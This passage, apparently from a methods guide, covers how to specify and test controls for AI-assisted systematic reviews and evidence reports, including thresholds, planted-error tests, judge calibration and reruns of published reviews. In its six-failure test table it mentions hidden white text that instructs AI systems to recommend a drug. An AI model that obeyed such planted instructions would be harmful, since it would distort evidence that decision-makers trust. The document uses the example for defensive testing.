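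For everything else, the reviewer should see the source passage next to the claim. SCILIRE, a tool described in *Using a Human-AI Teaming Approach to Create and Curate Scientific Datasets* (2026), retrieves the three paragraphs that best match an extracted value and bolds the matching words. A passage is safer than the model's explanation, which can make people trust a wrong answer more. Research cited in *Trusting the Tool* suggests that explanations reduce over-reliance when they make checking the answer easier than doing the task alone. The display shows passages only for values the model extracted, so reviewers also need a separate list of the outcomes each trial should report to catch omissions.

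When time is short, reviewers should start with the claims most likely to be wrong and those that would do the most harm if wrong. In *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR*, a test on health economics studies, AI extraction got about 25% of cost data and 9% of patient characteristics wrong. Suppose a report has 12 cost figures and 48 patient characteristics, and a reviewer has time to check 12 items. At these error rates, the 12 cost figures would contain about three errors on average, while 12 items chosen at random would contain about 1.5. The patient characteristics would still contain about four errors, so the reviewer should also check a sample of them if possible.

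Software can help direct people's attention to possible errors. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial, 72 physicians assessed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1 that was wrong in three. Half also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings from three different models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't separate the effects of the two cues, and it used planted errors. If all three rating models made the same unplanted mistake as ChatGPT, the light would be green and might make the physician less careful.

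A team can also measure reviewers' attention during ordinary work by planting known errors. It changes some entries in a copy of the extraction form, tells reviewers that it does this but not where, and counts how many of the errors they catch. Software keeps a list of the changes and reverses them before anyone uses the data. If a reviewer catches 17 of 20 planted errors, the catch rate is 85%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 62% to 97%. With an interval this wide, the team needs many more planted errors before it can compare reviewers.

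The planted errors also have to resemble the real ones. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, the catch rate was 82% for swapped digits and 31% for errors of definition. If a reviewer has found 34 real errors, the estimated total is about 41 at the 82% rate and about 110 at the 31% rate. A team that plants only swapped digits could therefore believe that about seven errors remain when the number is closer to 76.

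## Writing a control as a checkable requirement

A ministry ordering an AI-assisted report might specify only that "outputs must be accurate and reviewed." Nobody can test whether a report meets this requirement. If the cited sources fail to support 3 of the report's 200 claims, the supplier can call it accurate because 98.5% of the claims are supported, but the ministry can disagree because one of the three unsupported claims is the death rate it relied on. "Reviewed" is also too vague, because it could mean only that a manager skimmed the summary.

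A requirement is checkable if two people with the same records would agree on whether the team met it.

### The parts of a requirement

A usable requirement has nine parts. The table shows them for outdated sources and unsupported claims. A claim is critical here if an error in it could change the ministry's decision.

| Part | Outdated sources | Unsupported claims |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Failure | The report presents a source as current after its issuer replaced or withdrew it, or a journal retracted it | The cited source does not bear out the claim |
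| Step | Before drafting, and again on the day of release | After drafting, and again after any edit |
| Trigger | Every guideline cited and every study pooled | Every factual claim |
| Check | Software compares the source's dates with the date of the question and looks up retractions. A person confirms the dates of guidance behind critical claims | Software finds the supporting quote in the source, and a checker compares it with the claim. A person compares every flagged claim and every critical claim with the quoted passage |
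| Action on failure | Replace the source or label it as historical, and pool the results again | Correct the claim, find another source or delete it, then repeat the check |
| Measure | Share of planted outdated sources caught, and share of current ones wrongly flagged | Share of planted errors caught, and hours spent on false alarms |
| Threshold | At least 95% caught, at most 5% wrongly flagged, no open flags at release | At least 97.5% caught in critical claims and 50% in others, at most 20 hours on false alarms |
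| Responsible person | A named information specialist, who can block release | A named reviewer who did not write the draft and can block release |
| Record | Dates found, page consulted, time of lookup, decision | Claim, quote, source, verdict, reviewer, time |

The check gives a result for one item, while the measure shows how well the check works in general. A team needs both, because 200 passed claims mean little if the checker passes nearly everything.

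### Met on paper

A team can satisfy every row of this table and still cite outdated guidance. For example, a health agency might replace its guidance on beta-blockers with a document under a different title and leave the old page online without a notice that it has been replaced. The specialist would visit the old page, find no end date and complete the required record, and the report would cite the old page. The planted sources wouldn't expose this weakness if they all carried notices. The specialist should also search the agency's site for newer documents on the subject, and the test should include old guidance without a notice.

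The requirement for unsupported claims has a similar gap. The report of a trial that found no benefit from beta-blockers may begin by stating that the drugs reduce deaths after a heart attack, because the trial set out to test that belief. An AI system can quote this sentence as evidence that the drugs reduce deaths. The quote is in the source and entails the claim, so a reviewer who sees only that passage will approve it. The requirement should therefore specify that support for a result must come from the source's own results.

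### Setting the threshold

The right threshold depends on what a missed error costs compared with a false alarm. On a report with 200 claims, 20 of them unsupported, the most lenient checker that Goo and colleagues tested (54% of unsupported claims caught, 90% of supported ones passed) and the strictest (97% and 25%) would do this:

| | Lenient checker | Strict checker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unsupported claims missed | 9.2 | 0.6 |
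| Supported claims flagged | 18 | 135 |

The strict checker catches 8.6 more errors and raises 117 more false alarms, or 13.6 false alarms for each extra error. It is the better choice only if a missed error does more than 13.6 times as much harm as a false alarm. If a reviewer needs ten minutes to clear a false alarm, the break-even point is about two and a quarter hours of work. Correcting an error in a background paragraph later may take less time than that, which is why 50% is acceptable for ordinary claims in the table. The ratio is higher when errors are rarer, and would be about 74 if only 4 of the 200 claims were unsupported.

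For critical claims, the ministry can start from the risk it is willing to accept. Suppose two critical claims are unsupported, and the ministry accepts a 5% chance of missing at least one. If the process catches each with probability *s*, independently, then *s*² must be at least 0.95, so *s* must be at least 97.5%. The lenient checker alone would miss at least one 71% of the time. The strict one would do so 5.9% of the time, which is still slightly above the 5% limit, so a person has to read these claims too.

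### RAISE and the joint position statement

The main guidance for the field is Responsible use of AI in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE). Thomas and Hair describe its development in *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)*. People from Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration (which publishes reviews on social policy) and a network for automating systematic reviews led the first team, and more than 30 authors joined later. They ran a survey that drew 164 responses, posted one paper in September 2024 and expanded it to three in summer 2025. RAISE 1 has recommendations for each role, RAISE 2 covers building and evaluating tools, and RAISE 3 covers choosing and using them. The group has since revised the papers twice and submitted them to a journal. *Responsible use of AI in evidence Synthesis*, by the software company Nested Knowledge, summarises the framework and dates it April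 2026.

In late 2025, Cochrane, Campbell, the health research organisation JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence (CEE) endorsed RAISE's aims in a joint statement. Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues (2025), in *Position Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use in Evidence Synthesis*, set out these duties:

| Duty | What it involves | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Author responsibility | Authors justify their choice of tool and answer for its effect on the review | What performance is good enough |
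| Human oversight | Authors use AI with human oversight | Who checks what, and against which source |
| Reporting | Authors declare any AI that makes or suggests judgements, with its version, purpose, validation and limitations, and their own interests in it | How many outputs failed a check |
| Developers | Developers publish how the tool works, how it performed in evaluations and where it is weak | What happens if they don't |

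The judgements that authors must declare include decisions on eligibility, data extraction, certainty ratings and text summarising the strength of the evidence. Authors generally don't have to declare help with spelling or grammar. The endorsement isn't independent, because nine of the statement's 13 authors also worked on RAISE.

RAISE 3 is more specific. A team examines a tool's purpose, test data, validation, usability and terms of use, then decides to proceed, proceed with mitigations or stop. According to Flemyng (2026), in *What factors should you consider when deciding whether to use AI tools*, the decision for every tool based on a language model is currently to proceed with mitigations. The mitigation depends on the task, according to Flemyng and Lenkewitz in *Exploring responsible AI use in evidence synthesis*. The team has to validate the tool within its own review for screening,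 extraction and quality assessment, and a person has to verify the output when the tool drafts text or translates search queries.

Oversight remains the weakest part. Flemyng describes it as a conscious and justified decision to use AI, and writes that a team meets this expectation if it meets the other three (responsibility, rigour and reporting). A team could document such a decision without checking any number against its source. However, the 2026 version of Cochrane's reporting template asks authors to describe the steps they took to review, verify or override the AI's output, which the template in the joint statement did not.

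Of the six failures, Flemyng and colleagues explicitly name hallucination. They also partly address missing context by suggesting AI as a second screener where one person screening alone would wrongly exclude an estimated 13% of relevant studies. Thomas and Hair's outline of RAISE includes hallucinations and missed studies. It also mentions "data contamination", but this most likely means that a model saw the test answers during training, not that the literature contains synthetic data. Neither document has a specific check for outdated sources, source conflicts, adversarial inputs or synthetic studies. GRADE and INSPECT-SR fill some of these gaps, but the team has to write the requirements itself.

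### What agencies and buyers ask for

NICE advises the health service in England on which treatments to fund. In *Our position on the use of AI in evidence generation and reporting* (August 2024), NICE allows AI only where it has demonstrable value, and expects organisations that submit evidence, including manufacturers, to give a clear rationale. *Guidance and plans for AI at NICE* (Sonabend-Friend, 2026) still listed the statement as current in February 2026, and described position statements as preliminary guidance for methods still in development. NICE also plans to add early best-practice principles for generative AI.

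Canada's Drug Agency drew on NICE's statement for its own, which has much the same aims: transparency, rigour, and using AI only where it is appropriate and valuable. These are sensible, but the statement doesn't include a measure of value or rigour. A manufacturer could show that AI saved its staff 200 hours and call that demonstrable value, even if the submission had more errors as a result.

Procurement rules that only require suppliers to disclose AI use have a similar limit. A declaration in Deloitte's report for Newfoundland and Labrador would have given the province a reason to check the references, but wouldn't have identified the fake ones. A contract could instead require the supplier to deliver the passage behind each claim and a log of failed checks, and let the province withhold payment until a random sample passes.

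### Claim-level audit records

An outside checker can work much faster if the record links each claim to its evidence instead of only logging which documents were opened. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes a network of entries that connects each claim to its sources. The last column of the table below lists what an evidence team would need to add to cover the other failures.

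| Entry | Contents proposed by Rasheed and colleagues | Additions for evidence synthesis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source | Identifier, DOI or web address, excerpt, time | Dates of validity, retraction status, how much of the text arrived, where the data came from |
| Reasoning step | Identifier, inference, type of inference, model | The calculation, if the step produces a number |
| Claim | Identifier, wording, place in the report | Population and outcome, and whether the claim is critical |
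| Link | Whether one entry supports, contradicts, refines or is a prerequisite for another, and the strength of any support | Which checker scored it, and the reviewer's verdict |

Rasheed and colleagues propose four measures for such a record. One of them, soundness, is close to citation precision. The others are:

coverage = claims with a complete path back to a source / all claims

contradiction transparency = source conflicts reported / source conflicts among the retrieved documents

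audit effort = average minutes an expert needs to verify a claim

They illustrate every measure except audit effort with an invented answer that contains three claims. Without the record, coverage is 0.33, soundness is 0.25 and contradiction transparency is 0. With it, all three are 1. But they wrote both versions, so this isn't evidence that the record improves real reports. They also explain the 0.25 in two incompatible ways, as one valid citation out of four and as one traceable claim out of four, although the answer contains only three claims.

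Contradiction transparency also doesn't count conflicts with studies the system failed to retrieve. If a system finds REBOOT but not BETAMI-DANBLOCK, the retrieved documents may contain no conflict, and the measure is then undefined (0/0). The entry for a reasoning step records only what the model wrote about its reasoning, which may not be how it reached the conclusion.

Rasheed and colleagues argue convincingly that readers need to know which source supports a claim even when the claim is correct, in reply to some developers' objection that better models will make such records unnecessary. Their argument that software can check the links in milliseconds per claim is weaker, because they report no measurements and a person still has to read the critical passages. They also define a system as auditable only if checking a report takes far less effort than generating it, a standard that no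 human check could meet for a report an AI writes in five minutes. It would be fairer to compare the time spent checking with the time it would take to redo the research by hand.

### Fixed thresholds or case-by-case justification?

Fixed thresholds let a buyer compare suppliers. They also stop a team from measuring 85% and then deciding that 85% is good enough. Flemyng argues that defined thresholds support consistent decisions and prevent methods from deteriorating, but acknowledges that the field has not agreed on what the thresholds should be.

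The CESAR study is the most concrete attempt so far. Its protocol, Gartlehner, Banda and colleagues (2026), in *Cochrane evaluation of (semi-)automated review methods*, describes a test of AI tools within ongoing Cochrane reviews that can drop weak tools and add new ones along the way. Flemyng gives these limits for dropping a tool:

| Task and measure | Drop if the estimate is | Drop if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is |
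| --- | --- | --- |
| Screening, sensitivity | Below 80% | Below 95% |
| Full-text screening, specificity | Below 50% | Below 60% |
| Data extraction, sensitivity | Below 92% | Below 97% |
| Data extraction, major errors | Above 3% | Above 2% |

Even this table isn't fully checkable. Flemyng explains the last column as the most optimistic estimate, but the most optimistic estimate of an error rate is the lower end of the interval. A tool with 4 major errors in 400 items has an error rate of 1%, with an interval from 0.3% to 2.5%. A reviewer would drop this tool under the rule's literal wording but keep it under Flemyng's explanation.

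The limits for sensitivity come from a survey of users' expectations, not from the consequences of errors. Gartlehner, in *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods*, sets the minimum below what three quarters of users expect. (His slides also give slightly different limits for extraction, 90% and 98%.) Users may expect higher sensitivity than people achieve. If CESAR measures sensitivity the same way as the earlier study of six reviews, both methods in that study would fail, since sensitivity was 86.5% for people alone and 89.4% with AI.

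The limits are also better suited to a study looking for promising tools than to a ministry deciding whether to rely on one. A tool that kept 35 of 40 eligible studies would stay in CESAR because the confidence interval for that proportion reaches 95.8%, but the five studies it missed could reverse a conclusion.

The argument for case-by-case justification is that the same error rate can be harmless in one review and serious in another. Missing one study out of 200 hardly affects a map of what researchers have studied, while missing one trial out of five can change a treatment decision. Flemyng and colleagues ask review authors to consider who will use the review and how much error its conclusions can tolerate. *How we evaluate AI models for evidence synthesis*, by the review software maker Covidence, bases the minimum performance on the impact of an error and the degree of human oversight.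 This approach is reasonable only if someone has measured how many errors the overseers catch.

Case-by-case scoring can also hide a serious risk. The *Risk–Benefit Assessment Tool for Using AI in Evidence Syntheses* calculates

net score = benefit − (severity × likelihood ÷ 5).

If each rating runs from 1 to 5, as the formula suggests, a rare error of the greatest severity subtracts 1 point (5 × 1 ÷ 5), the same as a trivial error that is almost certain to happen. A modest time saving outweighs either. The scorer is also often the person who wants to use the tool.

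The case for a fixed minimum is stronger for critical claims and pooled results, because the ministry, rather than the supplier, bears the consequences of an error. Elsewhere, a team could set its own threshold if it justifies the choice in writing before it sees the tool's results and includes estimates of the harm a missed error and a false alarm would cause. The ministry can then dispute those estimates, which is easier than arguing about whether a finished report is "accurate".

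## Testing whether a control works

If a ministry requires a control to catch 95% of outdated sources, someone still has to test whether it does. A test has to show whether the control detects the error, whether the system acts on it, and whether the final conclusion improves, because catching errors doesn't guarantee a better report.

The review of droperidol and granisetron for nausea after surgery shows why the answers can differ. Its pooled risk ratio was 1.36 with the retracted trials and 0.94 without them. Suppose an AI-written report cites both the review and its trials. A lookup flags every retracted trial and the system deletes them from the reference list, but the ministry still gets the wrong number because the report takes the 1.36 from the review.

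Each question needs its own count. Of 100 planted errors, a control might flag 90, the system might act on 72, and the final conclusion might be right in only 40 cases. A supplier who reports only the first count can advertise a 90% success rate. The third count should include only errors that would change the conclusion if left uncorrected, since fixing a misspelled name can't improve the conclusion.

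### Planting errors

A seeded fault is an error that testers plant on purpose. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026), a test of hallucination detectors, explains why testers don't just wait for real errors: they are infrequent, unpredictable and costly to label. The procedure is simple:

1. People check a report and correct it until they agree that it is clean.
2. A tester copies it, plants one error, and records where the error is and what the right response would be.
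3. The control processes the altered copy and the clean one, without any sign of which is which.
4. The tester counts the planted errors it catches and the correct passages it flags.

Without the first step, a real error that a control finds in a supposedly clean report would count as a false alarm.

*FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and Payan, 2025) used language models to insert errors into peer-reviewed papers, producing 713 paper-error pairs in which the error invalidated a key claim. GPT-5 did best, but it identified only 39.1% of the errors when allowed ten guesses per paper. Because each pair had only one inserted error, most of the ten guesses would be false leads that a person would still have to check.

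Real errors may be much harder to find than planted ones. *DetailVerifyBench* (2026) tested whether models could locate errors in long image captions. Gemini 3 Pro's F1 score was 0.64 on planted errors and 0.10 on real ones, and GPT-5.4's scores were 0.45 and 0.07. The gap may be smaller for evidence reports, since they differ from captions. But the models ranked in much the same order on both kinds of error, which suggests that planted errors are better for choosing between two controls than for predicting how many real errors either will catch.

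*Mycelium* (2026), a study of hallucination tests, describes a middle option in which testers create conditions that are likely to make a model err on its own. For instance, they could remove the results table from a trial report and ask for the death rate. Any number the system invents is a genuine hallucination, although the conditions are still artificial. *OptArgus* (2026), which detects errors in mathematical models for planning problems, uses three test sets: clean items, planted errors and errors that models made unprompted. An evidence team could do the same, with errors from its own past reports as the third set.

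### Changing one thing at a time

A paired test gives the system two inputs that differ in one respect. The date-swap experiment changed the date of the question but not the document. To test for hidden instructions, a team could process the same paper with and without the hidden text.

The team writes down the right response to each version in a pair beforehand, runs both versions several times because models' answers vary, and counts the pairs in which both responses are right. A system that calls every source outdated gets half the responses right but none of the pairs. In some pairs, the versions should differ only in a detail that doesn't matter, such as the order of the authors' names, and the answer should stay the same. Paired tests give good evidence that a particular feature caused a change, but they don't show how often that feature comes up in real work.

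In a removal test, the team runs the whole system on a set of questions, then runs it again on the same questions with one control switched off. Suppose that of 200 conclusions, 18 are right only with the control and 6 are right only without it. The control adds a net 12 correct conclusions, or 6 percentage points. If the control made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 18 to 6 would occur about 2% of the time. The six are worth reading one by one because the control did harm in those cases.

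Removing one control at a time can make useful controls look worthless if they overlap. Suppose a citation check and a number check both catch the same 80 of 100 altered figures. Removing either one changes nothing, but a team that drops both for that reason will miss all 80. The team should therefore also test each control alone. Six controls have 64 possible combinations, but 14 runs are a reasonable start: one with all six controls, one with none, six with one control removed and six with one control alone.

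### One test set for six failures

A test set should pair every planted fault with something harmless that resembles it. Otherwise a control could get a perfect score by flagging everything. Here is an outline for a report on beta-blockers:

| Failure | Planted fault | Correct response | Harmless look-alike |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hallucination | A rate of 9.3% cited to a paper that gives 8.3% | Correct the figure | A difference of 0.2 points that the writer calculated from 8.3% and 8.1%. Keep it and label it as arithmetic |
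| Outdated source | A guideline that its issuer replaced under a new title, with no notice on the old page | Cite the replacement | A guideline from 2015 that still applies. Keep it |
| Source conflict | Two trials with opposite results on the same question, of which the draft mentions one | Report both, with the pooled result | Different results for two ranges of ejection fraction. Give each its own finding |
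| Missing context | A trial report without its last 20 pages, which list the side effects | Get the full copy, or state that side effects were unreadable | A complete report of a trial that never measured side effects. Enter "not reported" |
| Adversarial input | White text telling AI systems to recommend the drugs | Ignore the instruction and alert a person | A hidden image description for blind readers. Process the paper normally |
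| Synthetic data | A cohort of generated patients presented as real | Label it and keep it out of the pooled result | A real cohort study whose authors used AI to improve their English. Keep it |

Each row needs many versions on different medical topics, some easy and some hard. The hallucination row should also include fabricated references, with misprinted references to real papers as look-alikes. A tester scores every item once for each of the three questions.

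Planting all six faults in the same report saves work but can confuse the results. If the system rejects a paper because of its hidden text, it also removes the altered number that cites the paper, so the number check appears to have worked even though it did nothing. It is safer to plant most faults in separate reports and use a smaller set of reports with several faults to test how the controls work together.

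### How many tests are enough?

If a control fails in none of 300 tests, its true failure rate could still be nearly 1% at the 95% confidence level, the same limit as for the sample of 300 rejected records in screening.

That figure assumes 300 independent tests. If the tests are 300 sentences from three reports, one badly parsed PDF might cause errors in a hundred of them. In the extreme case, where all the sentences in a report are right or wrong for the same reason, the team has only three independent results, and three successes are compatible with a failure rate as high as 63%.

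Most cases lie somewhere in between. If each report has *m* claims, and errors in the same report have a correlation of ρ, then

effective number of claims = total claims / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ).

*Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (Fan, Niu and colleagues, 2025) found an average of 109 pairs of claims and sources per report from OpenAI's deep research agent. A hundred such reports contain nearly 11,000 pairs, but if results within a report have a correlation (ρ) of 0.1, these give only as much information as about 920 independent pairs.

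The comparison of AI-assisted and human-only extraction in six live reviews has the same problem. Gartlehner and colleagues give an interval of 90.4% to 91.6% for the accuracy of the AI-assisted method, which is what the standard formula gives for 9,341 independent items. But the items came from 63 studies, about 148 from each. If ρ were 0.05 (an assumption), the intervals would be about 89.3% to 92.7% for AI-assisted extraction and 87.2% to 90.8% for human-only extraction, so they would overlap.

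The easiest solution is to have software draw whole reports at random from the test set, with repeats allowed, and recalculate the score. It does this a few thousand times, and the middle 95% of the scores give the 95% confidence interval.

To establish with 95% confidence that a control catches at least 95% of outdated sources, a team could plant one in each of 59 reports and require the control to catch them all. However, a control that catches 98% of outdated sources would fail this test 70% of the time. If the team used 181 reports and allowed up to four misses, the same control would pass 70% of the time. The same numbers apply to look-alikes if the limit on false alarms is 5%.

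The precision of a sensitivity estimate depends on the number of eligible records, which can be small even when the total is large. In Zou and colleagues' screening test, sensitivity was 93% for one review and 86% for the other, both above the 80% pass mark they had set. The first review had 703 records, but its confidence interval of 66% to 100% implies that only about 14 were eligible. The second review's interval starts at 65%, so neither result rules out a sensitivity well below the pass mark.

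### Correcting for an imperfect judge

Rearranging the earlier formula for a judge model's score gives the true error rate from the share of claims that the judge flags:

true error rate = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

If the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 and flags 14% of claims, the true rate is (0.14 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.09 / 0.85, or about 10.6%.

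The correction is only as good as those two figures. If the specificity is really 0.90, the true rate is 5%, less than half as much. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives an interval that allows for this. In simplified form, with *p* as the share flagged, *e* as the corrected error rate, and *Se* and *Sp* as the sensitivity and specificity,

standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *e*)²*Sp*(1 − *Sp*)/*m*₀ + *e*²*Se*(1 − *Se*)/*m*₁) / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1),

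where *n* is the number of claims the judge graded, and people have labelled *m*₀ correct claims and *m*₁ errors to measure the judge. With 1,000 graded claims and 100 labelled ones of each kind, the interval runs from about 5.4% to 15.8%.

About three quarters of that uncertainty comes from the specificity, because most claims are correct and even a small false-alarm rate produces many false flags. Labelling 172 correct claims and 28 errors, instead of 100 of each, would narrow the interval slightly, to between 6.1% and 15.1%. The paper suggests first labelling about ten of each to find the best split. The formula also treats claims as independent, so claims from the same report need a wider interval.

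A team testing a control has to measure the judge's accuracy again on the new system's output, because the control may change the kind of text the judge reads. Suppose a control lowers the true error rate from 10% to 8% but makes the writing more hedged, and the judge's specificity on hedged sentences is 0.90 instead of 0.95. The judge will flag 16.4% of the new claims. Correcting that figure with the old specificity gives an estimated error rate of 13.4%, so the control seems to have made the report worse.

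*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* found a reversal like this in real data. On a set of biology questions, one judge's sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.38 for one model's answers but 1.09 for another's. A sum of 1 is no better than guessing. Using one calibration for both models could rank the better one lower, with an interval that made the wrong ranking look certain.

### Judges, experts and disagreement

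Zou and colleagues' judge model agreed closely with a human reviewer on ten draft reviews, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.99 depending on the section. Both scored the drafts against PRISMA, a checklist of what a systematic review should report. A draft can earn points for giving an effect and its confidence interval even if the model that wrote it made them up, and some of these drafts contained invented findings. The agreement therefore shows that the judge can apply a checklist, but it is little evidence that the judge can spot a wrong number.

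Fan and colleagues compared an AI judge with three experts on 120 reports, all from Qwen's agent. On support for claims, scored from −1 to 1, the judge differed from the experts' average by 0.29. The difference would probably be larger on new reports, because they had repeatedly adjusted the judge's prompts to match the experts' scores on these 120. They then used the judge to compare four systems, and Qwen had the best average support score (0.55, against 0.49 for OpenAI). Four of the eight authors worked at Alibaba, which makes Qwen. The ranking may still be right, but a judge tuned to one system's reports needs a fresh calibration before it is trusted to rank that system against others.

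All these corrections treat the human label as the truth, but people also disagree. In Gartlehner and colleagues' study, AI-assisted extraction was wrong on 9% of items and human-only extraction on 11%, so both must have been right on at least 80%. Yet the two versions matched on only 77.2%, so the adjudicators seem to have accepted two different answers as correct for at least 2.8% of items.

Even a few wrong labels can make an accurate judge seem to miss many errors. Suppose 100 of 1,000 claims are errors, and the people labelling them catch all 100 but also mark 5% of the 900 correct claims as errors. A perfect judge would then flag only 100 of the 145 claims labelled as errors, for an apparent sensitivity of 69%. At least two people should therefore label the sample separately, and the team should report how often their labels agreed before any discussion.

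### Rerunning published reviews

To test a whole system, a team can rerun a published review. The system gets the original question and eligibility criteria, and its search stops at the original search date. Software has to block access to the review, or the system may find it and copy the answer. The team then compares the included studies, extracted data, pooled result and conclusion with those in the review, in that order, to see where any difference began.

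*Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* (Cao, 2025) describes the best-known test of this kind. The otto-SR workflow reproduced and updated 12 Cochrane reviews in two days, equivalent to about 12 years of human work according to the preprint. *Automating Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, otto-SR's own project page, calls the performance "superhuman".

The revised abstract of the preprint *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* reports more modest results. The meta-analyses used otto-SR's output only after two people had reviewed every discrepancy. Two reviews gained a statistically significant result and one lost it. These changes are therefore evidence for otto-SR with two human reviewers, not for otto-SR alone, and they don't show that the new conclusions are right. Otto-SR found 114 eligible studies where the original reviews included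 64, but some of the extra studies may be newer than those reviews, because the reruns also brought them up to date.

The human check was probably necessary. In a separate test on 32,357 records, otto-SR screened with 97.9% specificity. At that rate, it would wrongly keep about 3,000 of the 146,276 records in the Cochrane test, compared with 114 eligible studies.

The comparison with people also needs care. The graduate-level researchers in the screening test had a sensitivity of only 81.7%, but the answer key was the original reviewers' decisions, and reasonable people may disagree about some of the "missed" studies. The model may also have had an unfair advantage. Published reviews list the studies they include, and if those lists were in the model's training data, it could have reproduced some answers from them.

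A paired test can detect some of this contamination. The tester changes a death rate in the trial report from 8.1% to 7.4% and asks the system to extract it. If the system answers 8.1%, it is using a figure from its training data instead of the one in the report. The tester can also compare results on reviews from before and after the model's training ended, though the newer reviews may differ in difficulty.

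Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues (2026), in *AutoSynthesis*, ran a more fully automated test. They used their system to assess whether messages written by language models are more persuasive than those written by people, and compared the result with a published meta-analysis. The system included five of the seven studies in the published analysis, plus three others, one of which was irrelevant. Its pooled effect was 0.143 (95% confidence interval 0.059 to 0.226), compared with 0.020 in the published analysis.

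They call these results broadly similar because the difference is within a tolerance of 0.20. That is far too wide for this question. Anything from −0.18 to 0.22 would have passed, including a result in which people are clearly more persuasive. Readers of the automated review would conclude that language models have an edge, but the original shows almost none. The new answer may still be right, since one of the added studies came out after the original search. A team should base its tolerance on how large a difference would change the decision.

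*Will generative AI help solve systematic literature reviews?* reports a larger programme, which compared AI output with completed reviews over two years. Accuracy on 51,352 extracted data points ranged from 98% to 100%, and completeness from 85% to 98%. Completeness was lower for some kinds of study, including those with non-significant findings, which could bias a conclusion even if every extracted figure is correct. For example, if 10 of 20 equally precise trials found a 20% reduction in deaths and the other 10 found no reduction, the average reduction is 10%. If the system misses three of the trials that found no reduction, the average rises to 11.8%.

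### Trials inside live reviews

Researchers can compare an AI-assisted process with people working without AI while a review is still under way, as Gartlehner and colleagues did in six reviews. At that stage, there is no published answer that the model could have memorized or copied. This comparison is the best test of how a tool performs in ordinary work, but it is slow and can miss errors that both methods make.

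CESAR, the Cochrane study with preset limits for dropping weak tools, works this way. Gartlehner plans to include 10 to 15 review updates (Cochrane says roughly 15) and assign the AI tools to them at random. Each fully automated task will run ten times within a day to check whether the output is stable. The study will also estimate how errors affect the meta-analyses and certainty ratings, so it should help answer the third question as well as the first. The protocol appeared in a journal in August 2026, and there are no results yet.

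CESAR is unlikely to settle how often AI changes a conclusion, because its sample is small and wasn't chosen at random, and its analysis will be exploratory. Gartlehner also discloses a conflict of interest. RTI International, one of his employers, bought a stake in 2024 in Nested Knowledge, which makes one of the two top-ranked tools. Cochrane scored the tools and its AI methods group ranked them, which helps, but it would be better if people without ties to either company also did the adjudication.

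### Scores that don't last

A team that keeps adjusting a system until it passes will end up with a score that is too high. Suppose 20 versions of a prompt each catch 80% of errors in the long run, and the team tries them all on 50 planted errors. If their results vary independently, the best will catch about 90% by luck, and the team will choose that one. Thomas and Hair advise using separate data for developing prompts and for evaluation. The team should not look at the evaluation data until it has finished making changes, and should replace that data once it has influenced any change.

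New test items also help against contamination. The test in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* can generate new errors for each round, so a model gains less from having seen the old ones.

A test result also applies only to the version of the system tested. Otto-SR's published figures come from GPT-4.1, o3-mini-high and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which are all well out of date. Newer models may do better, but the team shouldn't assume so, because Claude Opus 4.6 did worse than Opus 4.5 in the citation tests described earlier. Each test record should therefore name the model version, the prompts and the search tool, and the team should rerun the test when any of them changes. If the supplier can change the model without notice, the team should also run a small fixed test set every week.

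### When controls interfere

Controls that work individually can make a report worse when combined. Suppose a ministry asks in 2026 whether beta-blockers help patients with an ejection fraction below 40%. The benefit is well established, but the main trials date from around 2000. A filter that keeps only sources from the last ten years removes those trials and leaves the ones from 2024 and 2025, which excluded such patients. The system may then report that the drugs don't help. The recency filter would still pass its own test because the report contains no outdated sources.

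A filter that resolves conflicts by majority can discard a correct minority finding, such as the pooled analysis that found a benefit at an ejection fraction of 40–49%. If a recency filter runs first, it can remove one side of a disagreement, and the conflict check will then correctly report that the remaining sources agree.

Citation checks can interfere with conflict reporting. A checker that reads one source at a time may reject a sentence that cites both sides of a disagreement. If the system then deletes that sentence, the report loses the warning that the conflict control added.

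Measuring this takes four runs on the same questions: with neither control, with each one alone, and with both. The interaction is

interaction = score with both − score with the first only − score with the second only + score with neither.

Suppose the system reaches the right conclusion on 60 of 100 questions with neither control, 70 with the recency filter, 68 with the conflict filter and 66 with both. If the benefits added up, using both would give 78, so the interaction is 66 − 78 = −12. The team would do better with the recency filter alone. Estimating an interaction as precisely as a difference between two versions takes roughly twice as many questions, which may be one reason such tests are so rare. CESAR, for example, compares tools on separate tasks.

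Much of the interference comes from controls that delete material. If the recency filter labels the trials from 2000 as old instead of deleting them, the conflict check can still compare them with the newer trials, and the person who reads the labels can see that the older trials are the only ones that studied the right patients.
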